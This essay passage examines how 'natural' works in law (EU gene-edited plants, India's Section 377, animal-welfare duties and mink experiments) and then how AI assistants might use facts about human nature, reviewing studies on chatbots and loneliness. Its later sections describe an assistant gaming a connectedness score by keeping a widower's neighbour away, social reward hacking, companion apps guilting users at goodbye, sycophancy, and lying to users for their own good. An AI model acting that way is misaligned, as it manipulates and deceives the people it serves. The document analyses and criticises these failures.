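In June 2026 the EU adopted new rules, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). They exempt gene-edited plants that "could also occur naturally" or come from conventional breeding. For plants with targeted mutations, an annex turns this phrase into numbers:

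- Each change may replace or insert at most 20 nucleotides, the units of DNA, or delete any number of them.
- There may be at most three such changes in any stretch of DNA that codes for a protein.
- There may be at most 20 changes for each set of chromosomes. Barley has two sets, so it could have 40 changes, while bread wheat has six and could have 120.

The law firm Osborne Clarke describes this as a move from regulating how a plant is made to regulating its final genetic make-up. Breeders and officials can count nucleotides, so the new test should be much easier to apply than the old phrase. The limits are based on the kinds of changes scientists see in nature and conventional breeding, but the exact numbers are still a choice, since natural mutations sometimes insert thousands of nucleotides at once.

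The legislators considered more than naturalness. A plant that breeders have edited to tolerate herbicides can't be exempt, however small the edit, because growing such plants can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying. The legislators acknowledge in the Regulation that this can happen with any breeding technique. Organic farmers may not use even the exempt plants until legislators have considered whether gene editing fits the principles of organic farming. According to the European Commission, the new rules came into force on 16 July 2026 but apply only from 17 July 2028, and the older GMO rules cover gene-edited plants until then.

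### Against the order of nature

Criminal law has used the word "natural" with far worse results. Section 377 of the Indian Penal Code, enacted by the British colonial government in 1860, punished "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" with up to life in prison. The code did not define that order. In 1925 a court in Sind, now part of Pakistan, reasoned that the natural purpose of intercourse is the possibility of conception. Taken literally, that reasoning would criminalize sex between a married couple past the age of having children. Later judges asked whether an act was a "perversion", which is no easier to define.

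In practice, the law mostly threatened gay men and transgender people. The Delhi High Court ruled in 2009 that the law could not apply to consenting adults in private, but the Supreme Court reversed this in 2013. In September 2018, in *Navtej Singh Johar v. Union of India*, five Supreme Court judges unanimously struck down the law as it applied to consensual sex between adults. Chief Justice Dipak Misra argued in part that sexual orientation is itself natural. That may be true, but no one's freedom should depend on it, since some consenting adults choose what they do and should still be free to do it. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud argued more convincingly that "natural" and "unnatural" are too indeterminate to justify treating people differently.

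The court had in effect replaced naturalness with consent, much as American psychiatrists had turned to distress and impairment in 1973. Consent matters to the people involved, and although it can be hard to prove, judges know what evidence bears on it. Section 377 still applied to sex without consent, including the rape of men. In July 2024 a new criminal code replaced the old one and left the section out. Because the new code's definition of rape covers only female victims, men lost a protection that the old section had given them. The legislators were right to remove the reference to nature, but they should have put an offence based on consent in its place.

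### What stood behind the word

In *Ideas about naturalness in public and political debates* (2015), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, reviewed how journalists, politicians and scientists talk about nature. It distinguished people who use "natural" neutrally from those who think that nature is wise, that living things have natural purposes, that disgust is a sign of something wrong, or that interfering with nature offends God. The Council thought these differences could cause people to misunderstand each other. According to the Jamaica Observer's *What is 'natural' and 'unnatural'?* (2016), it advised avoiding the words "natural" and "unnatural" in public debate unless one is willing to explore the hopes and fears behind them.

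MercatorNet's *Upsetting the balance of nature* presents the review as an attempt to outlaw what the bioethicist Leon Kass called "the wisdom of repugnance", the idea that disgust can reveal a wrong before we can explain it. This seems unfair to the Council, since its advice leaves people free to use the words if they explain what they mean. Disgust can be a good reason to look for a harm, but Section 377 shows what can happen when a law relies on disgust without checking whether there is one.

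In most of these cases, officials could keep using "natural" or "normal" once they had defined it by something measurable, such as a height, a list of dyes or a number of nucleotides. The FDA found no such definition of "natural" for food in general, and judges are still waiting for an answer. Section 377 is an exception because it lasted 158 years without a settled test. Its vagueness may even have helped it last, since the police could use it to threaten people without having to secure a conviction.

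But a measurable substitute can also be a bad one. Normal birth and the caesarean rate were both precisely defined, but both drew attention away from whether mothers and babies were safe. People did not derive these substitutes from facts about nature. Even in the EU's rules for plants, where such facts were most useful, people had to choose the limits and then add exceptions to prevent harm.

The guidance premise therefore looks weak. If the company tells its assistant to provide what human nature needs, its engineers will have to turn that instruction into something they can test. They might decide that a person living alone needs four conversations with other people each week. The assistant could meet this target by arranging four dull chats for the widower, who might remain as lonely as before. The engineers would do better to check whether he is less lonely and has someone to turn to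 when he is ill. They could do this without settling how much company is natural.

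## Natural behaviour as a legal duty in animal care

Animal-welfare law makes a powerful caretaker responsible for the needs and behaviour of another living thing, which the rules on natural food and plants do not. This makes it the closest existing parallel to an assistant that provides what human nature calls for. Like the engineers, animal-welfare scientists have had to choose between counting how often a behaviour occurs and finding out whether the individual is better off for it.

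### What the law requires

In 1965 a British government committee led by the zoologist Roger Brambell reported on intensive farming. According to the animal charity Brooke (2015), it said that farm animals should be free to stand up, lie down, turn around, groom themselves and stretch their limbs. The Farm Animal Welfare Council, which advised the British government, later developed this into the Five Freedoms. The Farm Animal Welfare Council's *Report on the Welfare of Laying Hens* (1997) lists them:

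- freedom from hunger and thirst
- freedom from discomfort
- freedom from pain, injury and disease
- freedom to express normal behaviour, which takes enough space, proper facilities and the company of the animal's own kind
- freedom from fear and distress

The Council described these as ideals, not as standards for acceptable welfare, but lawmakers have since written similar ideas into binding rules. The Council of the EU's *Council Directive 98/58/EC* (1998) covers farm animals other than fish, reptiles and amphibians. It requires governments to make sure that farmers follow the rules in its annex, taking into account the animals' "physiological and ethological needs", where "ethological" means behavioural. The rules in the annex are more concrete. For example, farmers may not keep animals in permanent darkness or leave sharp edges on fittings.

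Section 9 of the UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare Act 2006* goes further by making it an offence for anyone responsible for an animal not to take reasonable steps to meet its needs as far as good practice requires. These include the need "to be able to exhibit normal behaviour patterns" and any need to live with, or apart from, other animals. So a dog's owner must give it the chance to run, but needn't make it run. The clause about company is also a better model for AI than a rule based on humans being a social species, since it allows for both a widower who needs company and an autistic adult who needs time alone.

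Whoever applies these words has a lot of room to decide what they require. Farmers have kept hens in cages for 28 years under a directive that mentions the birds' behavioural needs. EU law has banned bare cages for laying hens since 2012 but still allows cages with a nest, a perch and some litter. In 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, promised to propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023, but missed that deadline. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission must at least give a new timetable, as Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026) reports. Under a leaked plan, egg producers could have until 2040 to give up cages, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026).

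### Three views of animal welfare

People who agree that a hen's welfare matters may still disagree about what it consists of. Kornum, Röcklinsberg and Gjerris (2017), in *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science*, describe three views:

- *Feelings.* An animal fares well if it is free from pain, fear and hunger and has pleasant experiences.
- *Biological functioning.* It fares well if its body works properly, so the signs of trouble are disease, slow growth, stress and failure to breed.
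- *Natural living.* It fares well if it can behave as its species does, in surroundings that suit it.

The American philosopher Bernard Rollin made the best-known defence of natural living. He used Aristotle's word *telos*, meaning an end or purpose, for the set of functions and aims that make a pig a pig. He thought evolution had given animals these interests and that they had a right to live by them.

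People who hold different views among these three can reach different conclusions about the same animal. A caged hen may function well, in that she is healthy and lays an egg almost every day, but do little that a wild bird does. She may or may not feel bad about it. Browning (2019), in *The Natural Behavior Debate*, mentions that people disagreed about whether stalls for sows were acceptable because they had different ideas of welfare.

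### Why natural behaviour is too broad

In *Farm animal welfare* (2023), the biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins traces the fourth freedom to W. H. Thorpe, who wrote an appendix to the Brambell report. Thorpe believed that animals have instinctive urges and that suppressing them can cause intense and lasting distress. If that were true of every natural behaviour, a farmer who prevented any one would be harming the animal.

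Natural behaviour doesn't show that an animal is doing well, and may show that it isn't. Fleeing a predator and fighting are both natural, but being chased by a fox every morning wouldn't improve a rabbit's life. Dawkins points out that animals often behave naturally because something is wrong, as when they hide because they are afraid or search for food because they are starving.

Copying wild conditions can also deprive animals of something good. Wild tigers live mostly alone, so most zoos house them singly, but Browning cites evidence that captive tigers do better in pairs. Orangutans seem to benefit from computer games. Cows will push open heavy gates to reach an electric brush that grooms them while they stand still, and they choose it over rubbing against a tree. Dawkins concludes that they value the feeling of being rubbed rather than the act of rubbing.

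Lawmakers seem to have noticed part of the problem. A new regulation on dogs and cats, in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), requires breeders, sellers and shelters to let the animals show "species-specific and social non-harmful behaviour" and to consider each animal's individual needs. The word "non-harmful" excludes harmful behaviour even if it is natural, which the bridge premise needed to do in the case of revenge. A list of what dogs naturally do could not have supplied that restriction.

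### How hard will a mink push?

Dawkins and others proposed finding out what animals value by making them work for it. Researchers put a resource behind a door, add weight to the door and see when the animal gives up. They can then treat the weight as a price and calculate how sensitive demand is to it:

elasticity = −(change in log visits) ÷ (change in log price)

If the work required for each visit to a resource doubles and an animal's visits fall from 20 a day to 10, its elasticity of demand is 1. If visits fall only to 18, its elasticity is about 0.15, which suggests the animal regards the resource as close to a necessity.

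Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough used this method on American mink in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (2001). Wild mink hunt in water, while farmed mink live in wire cages less than a metre long. According to the researchers' manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, each of sixteen mink had an ordinary farm cage and seven extra compartments. Six of the compartments each held one of the following: a pool 20 cm deep, a raised platform, a second nest, a tunnel, toys, or new objects such as traffic cones, which the researchers changed every day. The seventh was empty, in case the mink just wanted more space. The researchers put weights of 0 to 1.25 kg on the doors, using each weight for a week.

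The mink worked hardest for the pool by all four of the researchers' measures, including the highest price they would pay and the elasticity of their demand. The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine:

| What the mink went without | Change in cortisol |
|---|---|
| Food | up 50% |
| The pool | up 34% |
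| The second nest | no increase |
| The empty compartment | no increase |

Farmers had bred these minks' ancestors in captivity for over 70 generations, so a need can apparently outlast the way of life that produced it. The comparison with food is less certain. The manuscript reports no significant difference between the rise in cortisol after losing the pool and the rise after losing food, but its printed test result (*t* = 2.47 for 14 animals) would normally count as significant. Either that figure is a misprint or losing the pool was less stressful than losing food. Cortisol also rose most in the mink that became most active without the pool, and activity alone can raise cortisol.

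A more basic doubt is whether a mink that has never swum would miss swimming. These mink had already used the pool, so they may have missed something they had learned to enjoy. *To swim or not to swim*, a 2008 review by Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, concluded that swimming was not a true behavioural need. Jonathan Cooper, who had worked on the 2001 experiment, co-wrote the review. Some mink never swim when they have the chance, and studies comparing mink with and without pools have produced conflicting results on whether pools reduce stress.

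Kornum and colleagues reply that this standard for a need is too strict. In one study, 18 young mink that had never seen a pool all swam at least once during a ten-day trial. In another, hiding the pool behind a screen didn't weaken the animals' efforts to reach it, although hiding toys changed how they responded to the toys. The evidence seems good enough to say that mink miss swimming if they know about it, but it is weaker for other mink. Kornum and colleagues would give the mink the benefit of the doubt. *Welfare of animals kept for fur production*, by the EU's food safety agency, EFSA, likewise includes open water among the changes that would substantially improve mink's lives.

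The EU will ban mink farming from August 2027. Species Unite's *Once the world's leading producer, Denmark will end mink fur farming* explains that the ban follows from the listing of the American mink as an invasive species, which is unrelated to any duty to allow natural behaviour.

An animal's needs can come and go. A hen that is about to lay an egg will work hard to reach a nest, but the nest matters little to her at other times. Averaging her efforts over a whole day would hide how much it matters just before she lays.

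Hens will also work for litter, which they use for scratching and dust-bathing, but effort alone doesn't show whether they are seeking pleasure or relieving frustration. If they want litter for pleasure, that is still a reason to provide it, but a farmer who could afford only litter or a nest would have more reason to choose the nest.

### Good in itself or only a sign?

Browning thinks that people resist dropping naturalness, even if effort and stress are better evidence, because they disagree about what welfare is. Some think that living according to its nature is good for an animal in itself, whatever it feels. Others think that only the animal's experience counts, so natural behaviour matters when it feels good or prevents something that feels bad.

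The best argument for the first side is a thought experiment. Tigers in zoos often pace, apparently because they can't roam or hunt. In the thought experiment, a zoo breeds only its sleepiest tigers until it has a "torpid tiger", which is healthy, has no wish to hunt and dozes contentedly all day. Nothing frustrates this animal, yet many people feel that something has gone wrong with its life.

Browning offers two explanations for the feeling. It may reflect our own preferences, because we admire fierce tigers and are disappointed by sleepy ones. Or the torpid tiger may be missing pleasures, such as the thrill of a hunt, that an ordinary tiger with a good life would have. The second explanation works only if the torpid tiger is less happy. If we stipulate that it enjoys its naps as much as any tiger enjoys a hunt, some people will still object, and Browning has to rely on the first explanation.

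For animals, that seems to be enough. Rollin described this kind of unease as aesthetic at root, and he did not think an animal's telos was sacred. He thought it was wrong to frustrate the nature an animal has, but not necessarily wrong to breed animals with a different nature. So even the main defender of telos cared about it largely because frustrating it matters to the animal.

The case against valuing natural behaviour for its own sake is simpler. A tree can be a perfect specimen, but we don't think breaking off one of its branches is like pulling off a cat's ear, because the cat feels pain. A starving wolf is living naturally but badly, and painkillers help animals even though they are unnatural. If two animals were equally healthy and felt equally well, it is hard to say how the one living more naturally would be better off.

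Natural behaviour is still a useful sign of what animals may need. Dawkins observed that red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, spent much of their time foraging even when people fed them regularly. This gave researchers a reason to test whether hens need to forage, but didn't prove that they do.

### From kept animals to people

An assistant could likewise treat facts about human nature as a source of guesses, then look for frustration when something prevents a behaviour. If the widower sleeps badly and grows irritable whenever his neighbours are away, he probably misses them, even if he says he prefers the machine. The assistant also has no reason to copy our ancestors' lives, just as a farmer doesn't have to plant trees for cows that prefer a brush.

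Effort alone is a poor guide because it only measures preference in another way. The teenager would push a heavy door for sweets, and the widower might push a heavier one for his assistant. Measuring stress doesn't fully solve this, since a smoker without cigarettes is stressed too. Dawkins accepts that what animals want has to be balanced against their long-term health. For a person, the assistant would have to consider the effects over months as well as on the first bad evening.

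Researchers use weighted doors because a mink can't tell them what it wants or why. People can, and they can also decide that a frustration is worth bearing. The nun may sometimes long for a husband and children, and a cortisol test might even detect it, but she can say what her vow is for and change her mind about it. The company also couldn't lock her or anyone else out of something for a day to see what happened, unless they had agreed to it and could stop.

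The torpid tiger case is also more troubling when applied to people. If the assistant gradually made the widower want less company until he was content with none, we could object without appealing to his telos. He had friends and plans of his own, and the assistant would have changed what he cared about without asking him.

The legal duty to animals also covers only those that someone owns or is otherwise responsible for, as the environment department, Defra, explains in its notes to the Animal Welfare Act. An owner can fulfil the duty for years and then lawfully have a healthy animal put down. A slave-owner who gave people good food, friends and plenty to do would still wrong them by owning them, even if they showed no sign of stress. An assistant that managed the widower's life as a good zoo manages a tiger's would wrong him in a similar way, however well it understood his needs. It may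 suggest that he visit his neighbours, but it should stop if he has heard the suggestion and tells it to.

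## How an AI system could use facts about human nature

An assistant that stops suggesting visits when the widower tells it to is still using a fact about human nature, since it made the suggestion because most people need company. It just doesn't treat that fact as the last word. Designers could give such facts at least four roles in an AI system's objectives:

- *Whole target.* The system tries to bring about what human nature calls for, and nothing else counts.
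- *Minimum.* The system has some other goal, such as following instructions, but must not push anyone below a certain level of sleep, food, safety or human contact.
- *Default.* The system assumes that a new customer has the usual needs, and changes its mind as it learns about her.
- *Evidence about endorsement.* The system aims at what people would approve of on reflection, and uses facts about human nature to predict what that is.

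These roles ask very different things of the five premises:

| Role | Existence | Knowledge | Bridge | Reach | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole target | A full set of natural needs and behaviours | What is in the set | Being natural is itself a reason | Everyone | Settles nearly every choice |
| Minimum | A few shared needs | What happens to people who go without | Only that going without is harmful | Nearly everyone | Rules some actions out |
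| Default | Needs that most people have | Roughly how common they are | Only that meeting them usually helps | Most people | Says where to start |
| Evidence about endorsement | Patterns in what people come to approve of | How reliable the patterns are | Not needed, since approval supplies the reason | Only people who fit the pattern | Suggests what to ask |

Making human nature the AI's whole target is the only use that needs all five premises at full strength, and the bridge, reach and guidance premises are weaker than that. With a powerful system, this use could be more dangerous than serving whatever people click on, though it may tempt designers because it sounds safer.

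### Natural needs as the whole target

Engineers can't score a system on a need directly, so they use a proxy, something measurable that usually goes with the need. Suppose the company scores its assistant by how connected the widower says he feels at bedtime, from 0 to 10. An evening with a neighbour scores 6 and does him 6 units of good, while an evening with an early version of the assistant scores 4 and does him 2. The assistant therefore gets its best score by inviting the neighbour.

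The company then improves the assistant until an evening with it scores an 8, though it still does him only 2 units of good. Now the assistant gets its best score by keeping the neighbour away. The instruction is the same, and the proxy worked well while the assistant was bad at producing the feeling by itself. A sweet maker exploits the taste for sugar in much the same way, but the assistant can adjust what it does for each user every night.

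A system can also raise its score by changing the people it serves. The need for sleep is hard to manipulate, but people's reports of how well they slept are easier to influence, and some needs may change too. If the widower gradually came to need less companionship, like the zoo's torpid tiger, the assistant could fully meet his needs with little effort. The company could fix the list of needs in advance so that making people need less doesn't count as success. But the assistant would then have a reason to resist changes that people want, such as the nun's efforts to become content with solitude.

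The system would also have no reason to protect anything the list leaves out. If the list includes friendship but not privacy, the assistant could eavesdrop on its customers to check on their friendships.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) explains why this problem gets worse in a long relationship. Alignment researchers usually assume that a person's goals and feedback come from outside the system. But an AI that someone talks to every day may influence both what he wants and how he judges whether he is getting it. "Socioaffective alignment" means aligning an AI with human goals while taking account of how the person and the AI influence each other.

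The corresponding failure is "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape people's preferences and perceptions for a short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of their well-being. The name comes from reward hacking in machine learning, where a cleaning robot might knock over vases to create more mess to clean up. Like flattery by an AI, social reward hacking can arise without anyone intending it.

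Kirk and colleagues organise the difficult choices around the three needs of self-determination theory:

- *Competence.* Should the AI do a task for someone now, or let her struggle so that she learns to do it?
- *Autonomy.* How can people tell which of their choices are their own when the AI has helped to form their preferences?
- *Relatedness.* How should people balance the comfort of an AI companion against their need for other people?

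They use the needs to decide which questions to ask, and mostly leave the answers open. This seems the right way to use them. So their proposal doesn't make human nature the goal, though they do want AI to support our nature as social beings and not exploit it.

They also argue that a relationship with an AI is significant because the user perceives it as a relationship, whether or not the AI feels anything. That may be correct as psychology, but it makes the widower's case harder to judge. If the assistant is good enough, he will perceive a relationship whether or not the relationship helps him, so we have to look at what happens to him over time.

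### Does talking to a machine meet the need for company?

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend were lonelier. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with AI companions must have had one. The researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI makes them lonely, or something else explains both.

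Experiments can help separate these explanations. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. After adjusting for time spent chatting, people assigned personal topics ended up very slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, and both voice groups very slightly less lonely than the text group.

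The time people spent with the chatbot seemed to matter more. Those who used it for longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended on it more, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely and how sociable they had been at the start. But participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so something else in their lives may explain both the longer use and these outcomes. Everyone in the study also had a chatbot, so the study can't show how they would have fared without one.

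Two more recent experiments did include people without a chatbot. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), from the University of British Columbia, describes a study of 296 first-term students. For two weeks, each student texted another student chosen at random, chatted with an AI "friend" the researchers had designed to be as supportive as possible, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the AI friend did no better than the journal.

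*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the other, much larger experiment, in which researchers from the CESifo network in Munich followed 12,365 French adults for 28 days. Half of them had personal conversations with chatbots, while the rest carried on as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but compared with the other group they became lonelier and less satisfied with life, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggests that a chatbot may sometimes keep people dwelling on their grievances. If so, part of the harm could come from thinking about one's problems every day, which people can also do without a chatbot.

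Some evidence points the other way. Osmonbekov also mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. The widower has more in common with these participants than with first-year students. But people often join such programmes when they are loneliest, and some would have felt better anyway, so we would need a comparison group to know how much the chatbot helped.

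In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested one explanation for why people keep talking to chatbots even if doing so doesn't relieve their loneliness. They altered a language model's internal activity to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm, funny and apparently interested in the user. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

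At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Over the same month, people became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warm versions, and felt less understood. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, and they found no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health. This resembles the worry about AI providing cues without benefits. The changes were small, though, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI.

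*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* gives another reason why ratings don't reveal the problem. Most participants preferred the flattering AI because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Feeling understood is usually a good sign that someone has a friend, but a company that trained its assistant to produce that feeling would make it more popular even if its advice didn't improve.

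There is less evidence that AI companions are addictive in themselves. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial in which people either chatted with Replika, a companion app, or played word games. The researchers predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial of the same design with 183 people, in which the word games were more habit-forming. But it also describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when people said goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty. These tactics increased engagement, so some of the danger may come from design choices that companies could change.

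### An assistant that only helps with chores

Limiting an assistant to practical jobs may not be enough to keep it from making users lonelier. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, most of whom used it mainly to get things done. Only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day, and enforced this by blocking access to more than thirty assistants.

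Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. This group also met more people face to face and felt better supported. There was no clear difference in how long they worked. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, and the two-week group also felt more competent and autonomous.

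These effects are small, and only 442 people answered the last survey. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, so some may have made an effort to see people or expected to feel better. Giving up AI had no clear effect on their mood or general well-being. Still, the result fits ordinary experience. The widower may once have gone next door to ask how to bleed a radiator and stayed for tea. An assistant that answers the question removes that reason to visit, even if it never pretends to be his friend.

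The evidence so far suggests that talking to a chatbot doesn't usually meet the need for companionship and may make that need slightly harder to meet. But the trials lasted only weeks and measured averages over people who mostly had friends. They give the company good reason not to count conversations with its assistant as companionship, but they don't show whether this particular widower is worse off.

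### Scoring chatbots on autonomy, competence and relatedness

Trials like these are slow, and companies release new models every few weeks. Researchers have therefore begun to score chatbots on human needs without waiting for human results. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, had four models from 2025 advise seven simulated people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. Another AI model then read the conversations and rated how well each chatbot had supported the person's needs, from 1 to 7:

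| Chatbot | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.90 | 4.38 | 4.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.90 | 5.86 | 5.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.29 | 5.14 | 5.10 |
| Mistral Medium | 3.76 | 3.67 | 3.86 |

All four chatbots talked more than the person they were meant to help, from about 1.8 to 3.3 times as much, and tended to offer solutions before finding out what was wrong. Developers can see this fault in a transcript and correct it. The ratings for needs are harder to interpret. A simulated carer can't be lonely, so a 5 for relatedness means the conversation *reads* as if it would make someone feel connected. Kirk's British trial found that a chatbot can give people that feeling for a while without doing them any good. A company that trained its assistant to raise these scores would be training it to sound as if it meets people's needs, whether or not it does.

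Tests of this kind are more useful for catching bad behaviour. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 short conversations between ten leading models and simulated teenagers and adults. The models showed the behaviour that experts wanted in 68.7% of the tests of good behaviour, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests of harmful behaviour. Human experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Conversations of six turns can't show how months with an assistant would affect someone, but they can reveal failures that don't depend on long-term effects, such as encouraging a teenager to stay up all night.

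### A default that evidence can override

Facts about people in general are most useful to an assistant when it has little information about the user. Suppose that 90% of people need frequent company. When the autistic adult first switches the assistant on, it should put the probability that she does too at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1.

It then notices that she turns down most invitations. Suppose this is four times as likely in people who don't need frequent company as in people who do. By Bayes' rule, the assistant divides the odds by four for each independent sign of this strength, so after *n* signs:

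odds that she needs frequent company = 9 × (1/4)ⁿ

After one sign, the odds that this is true of her are 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. If she is also reliably more cheerful after a quiet week, and this sign is as strong as the first, the odds fall to about 0.56 to 1, or 36%. So two good observations are enough to make the assistant doubt that something true of nine people in ten is true of her.

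But the signs have to be independent. If she turns down invitations and also says she dislikes parties, the assistant has probably learned the same thing twice, and dividing by four each time would make it overconfident.

More importantly, the assistant must not have caused the sign. Suppose the widower says he would rather spend his evenings with the assistant. If months of flattery have made people who need company as likely to say this as people who don't, his statement doesn't help tell which he is, and the estimate should stay at 90%. The assistant should rely instead on signs it couldn't have produced, such as how often he saw his friends before he bought it, or how he feels after a week at his sister's.

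What the assistant should do depends on how much harm each mistake would cause, as well as on the probability. Suppose asking the autistic adult whether she would like more company does 5 units of good if she needs it and 1 unit of harm if she doesn't, because the question is annoying. Asking is then worthwhile if the probability that she needs company is above 1/6, or about 17%. Filling her evenings with visitors might also do 5 units of good if she needs company, but 10 units of harm if she doesn't, so the probability would have to be above two-thirds. At 36%, the assistant should ask but not invite anyone. Even at 90%, it would be sensible to ask first, since asking does little harm and her answer might be informative.

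All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured what share of people need frequent company. It is also unclear whether the assistant should start from a figure for all adults or one for autistic women. But starting from the wrong group is much less serious for a default than for a standard of health, because the assistant will correct its poor guesses after the first few weeks, provided that it adjusts to the evidence.

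### A minimum for people or for the machine

Defaults can fail when the evidence is misleading, so a company may also want some limits that no evidence about a customer's preferences can remove. Kazeev and Phan propose limits of this kind, but theirs (accuracy, honesty and lawfulness) apply to how the *AI* behaves. The system can't break these limits to be more successful, so if it can't help within them, it should refuse.

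They answer the charge that such a floor is just a Western preference by pointing out that each item is judged by a standard other than popular opinion. For example, an accurate statement has to match reality, and an honest one has to match what the system represents as true. They leave disputes without such a standard, like how much people should rely on their families in old age, to local custom and individual choice.

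This floor excludes a lot of bad conduct. For example, an honest assistant couldn't tell the widower it had missed him all day if it hadn't. But the floor doesn't cover his needs. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's own goal decides what counts as success, so an accurate, honest and lawful assistant might help the teenager stay awake three nights in a row before her exams. They do allow separate safety rules against lawful but harmful answers, and facts about human nature would help in writing them. The effects of going without sleep don't depend on what anyone thinks of sleep, so a limit based on those effects seems to pass Kazeev and Phan's own test.

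A minimum based on needs should restrict the assistant rather than its customers. The nun may fast and the teenager may have one bad night, but the company can rule out an assistant that keeps someone awake to prolong a conversation, discourages him from seeing friends, or hides that he is becoming ill. These limits depend on only a few well-established facts about what harms people and, like any minimum, will leave most of the assistant's decisions open.

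### Flourishing on the user's terms

Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to provide more than a minimum, and they would let users and communities define flourishing for themselves. They compare AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, in which researchers learned a great deal about mental illness before many of them asked what makes a life go well.

They distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". Guidance is consented if a person authorises the system to help her bring her current behaviour into line with her own larger goals. For example, a person who wants to drink less might ask the assistant to question any order for wine. If the company had chosen that goal for her, it would be an imposition. People who just want a system that follows instructions could have one.

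This doesn't make human nature the whole target, but facts about it can still help people choose. Kirk's British trial, for instance, suggests that people end up liking a friendly AI less than they did at first, which is useful to know before choosing one. But the widower could sincerely authorise his assistant to replace his neighbours *because* it has already weakened his interest in them. Users and communities may also disagree. If the autistic adult's family thinks a good life is a sociable one, somebody has to decide whether the assistant in her home should follow her view or theirs. It should surely follow hers, but that answer depends on a view about who has authority over her life, not on any account of flourishing.

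AI companies have taken similar positions in documents describing how their models should behave. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asked its Claude models to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It accepted reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and generally favoured autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the person who chooses it. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to mention possible problems with a user's plan but respect the user's final decision. In October 2025 it added a section on real-world ties, which discourages the models from contributing to isolation or emotional reliance.

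In the terms used here, both companies treat the need for other people mainly as a default, with limits on what the model itself may do to undermine it. Under Anthropic's test of reliance, facts about human nature can also be evidence of what users would endorse. For example, people who gave up AI for two weeks in Zhao and colleagues' experiment later reported using it less than the other participants did, although they were free to go back to it. Perhaps they had found that they preferred living with less of it, which would suggest that other users might endorse using it less if they tried a break. But this evidence is weak, because the records that some participants shared showed no clear difference in use.

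### Is this still paternalism?

A critic can say that all these roles let a company interfere in people's lives. The widower didn't buy his assistant to improve himself, and we might think it rude to keep asking a friend's widowed father about his social life. The company also profits from the widower's attention and has never met him. Pope Leo XIV's worry about a few people choosing everyone's morality also applies to choosing everyone's defaults.

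One reply is that the company can't avoid influencing him, since even an assistant that never mentions the neighbours affects how often he sees them, especially if it is always available to talk. This is true, but it doesn't make every kind of influence acceptable. The company could reduce its influence by having the assistant encourage less conversation before it tries to manage his friendships.

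People often do better when they are a little too confident, so an assistant trained only on results could learn to deceive them for their own good. It might tell the widower that his neighbour had been asking after him when she hadn't. He might visit her, enjoy himself and never find out. Kazeev and Phan compare this with flattery, since both are deception and differ only in whether the aim is approval or results. They would forbid the lie however much good it did. It is hard to see how people could trust an assistant that told such lies, because they would have to wonder whether each encouraging thing it said was true.

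The assistant also needs his permission, because it could be honest and still pester him every evening. He should give it when the assistant has had the least chance to influence his answer, so the company could ask during setup whether he would like a reminder if he stops seeing people, and how often. He could change this later, but the assistant would first tell him what he had asked for and how his habits had changed since. If he still wanted to end the reminders, it would stop.

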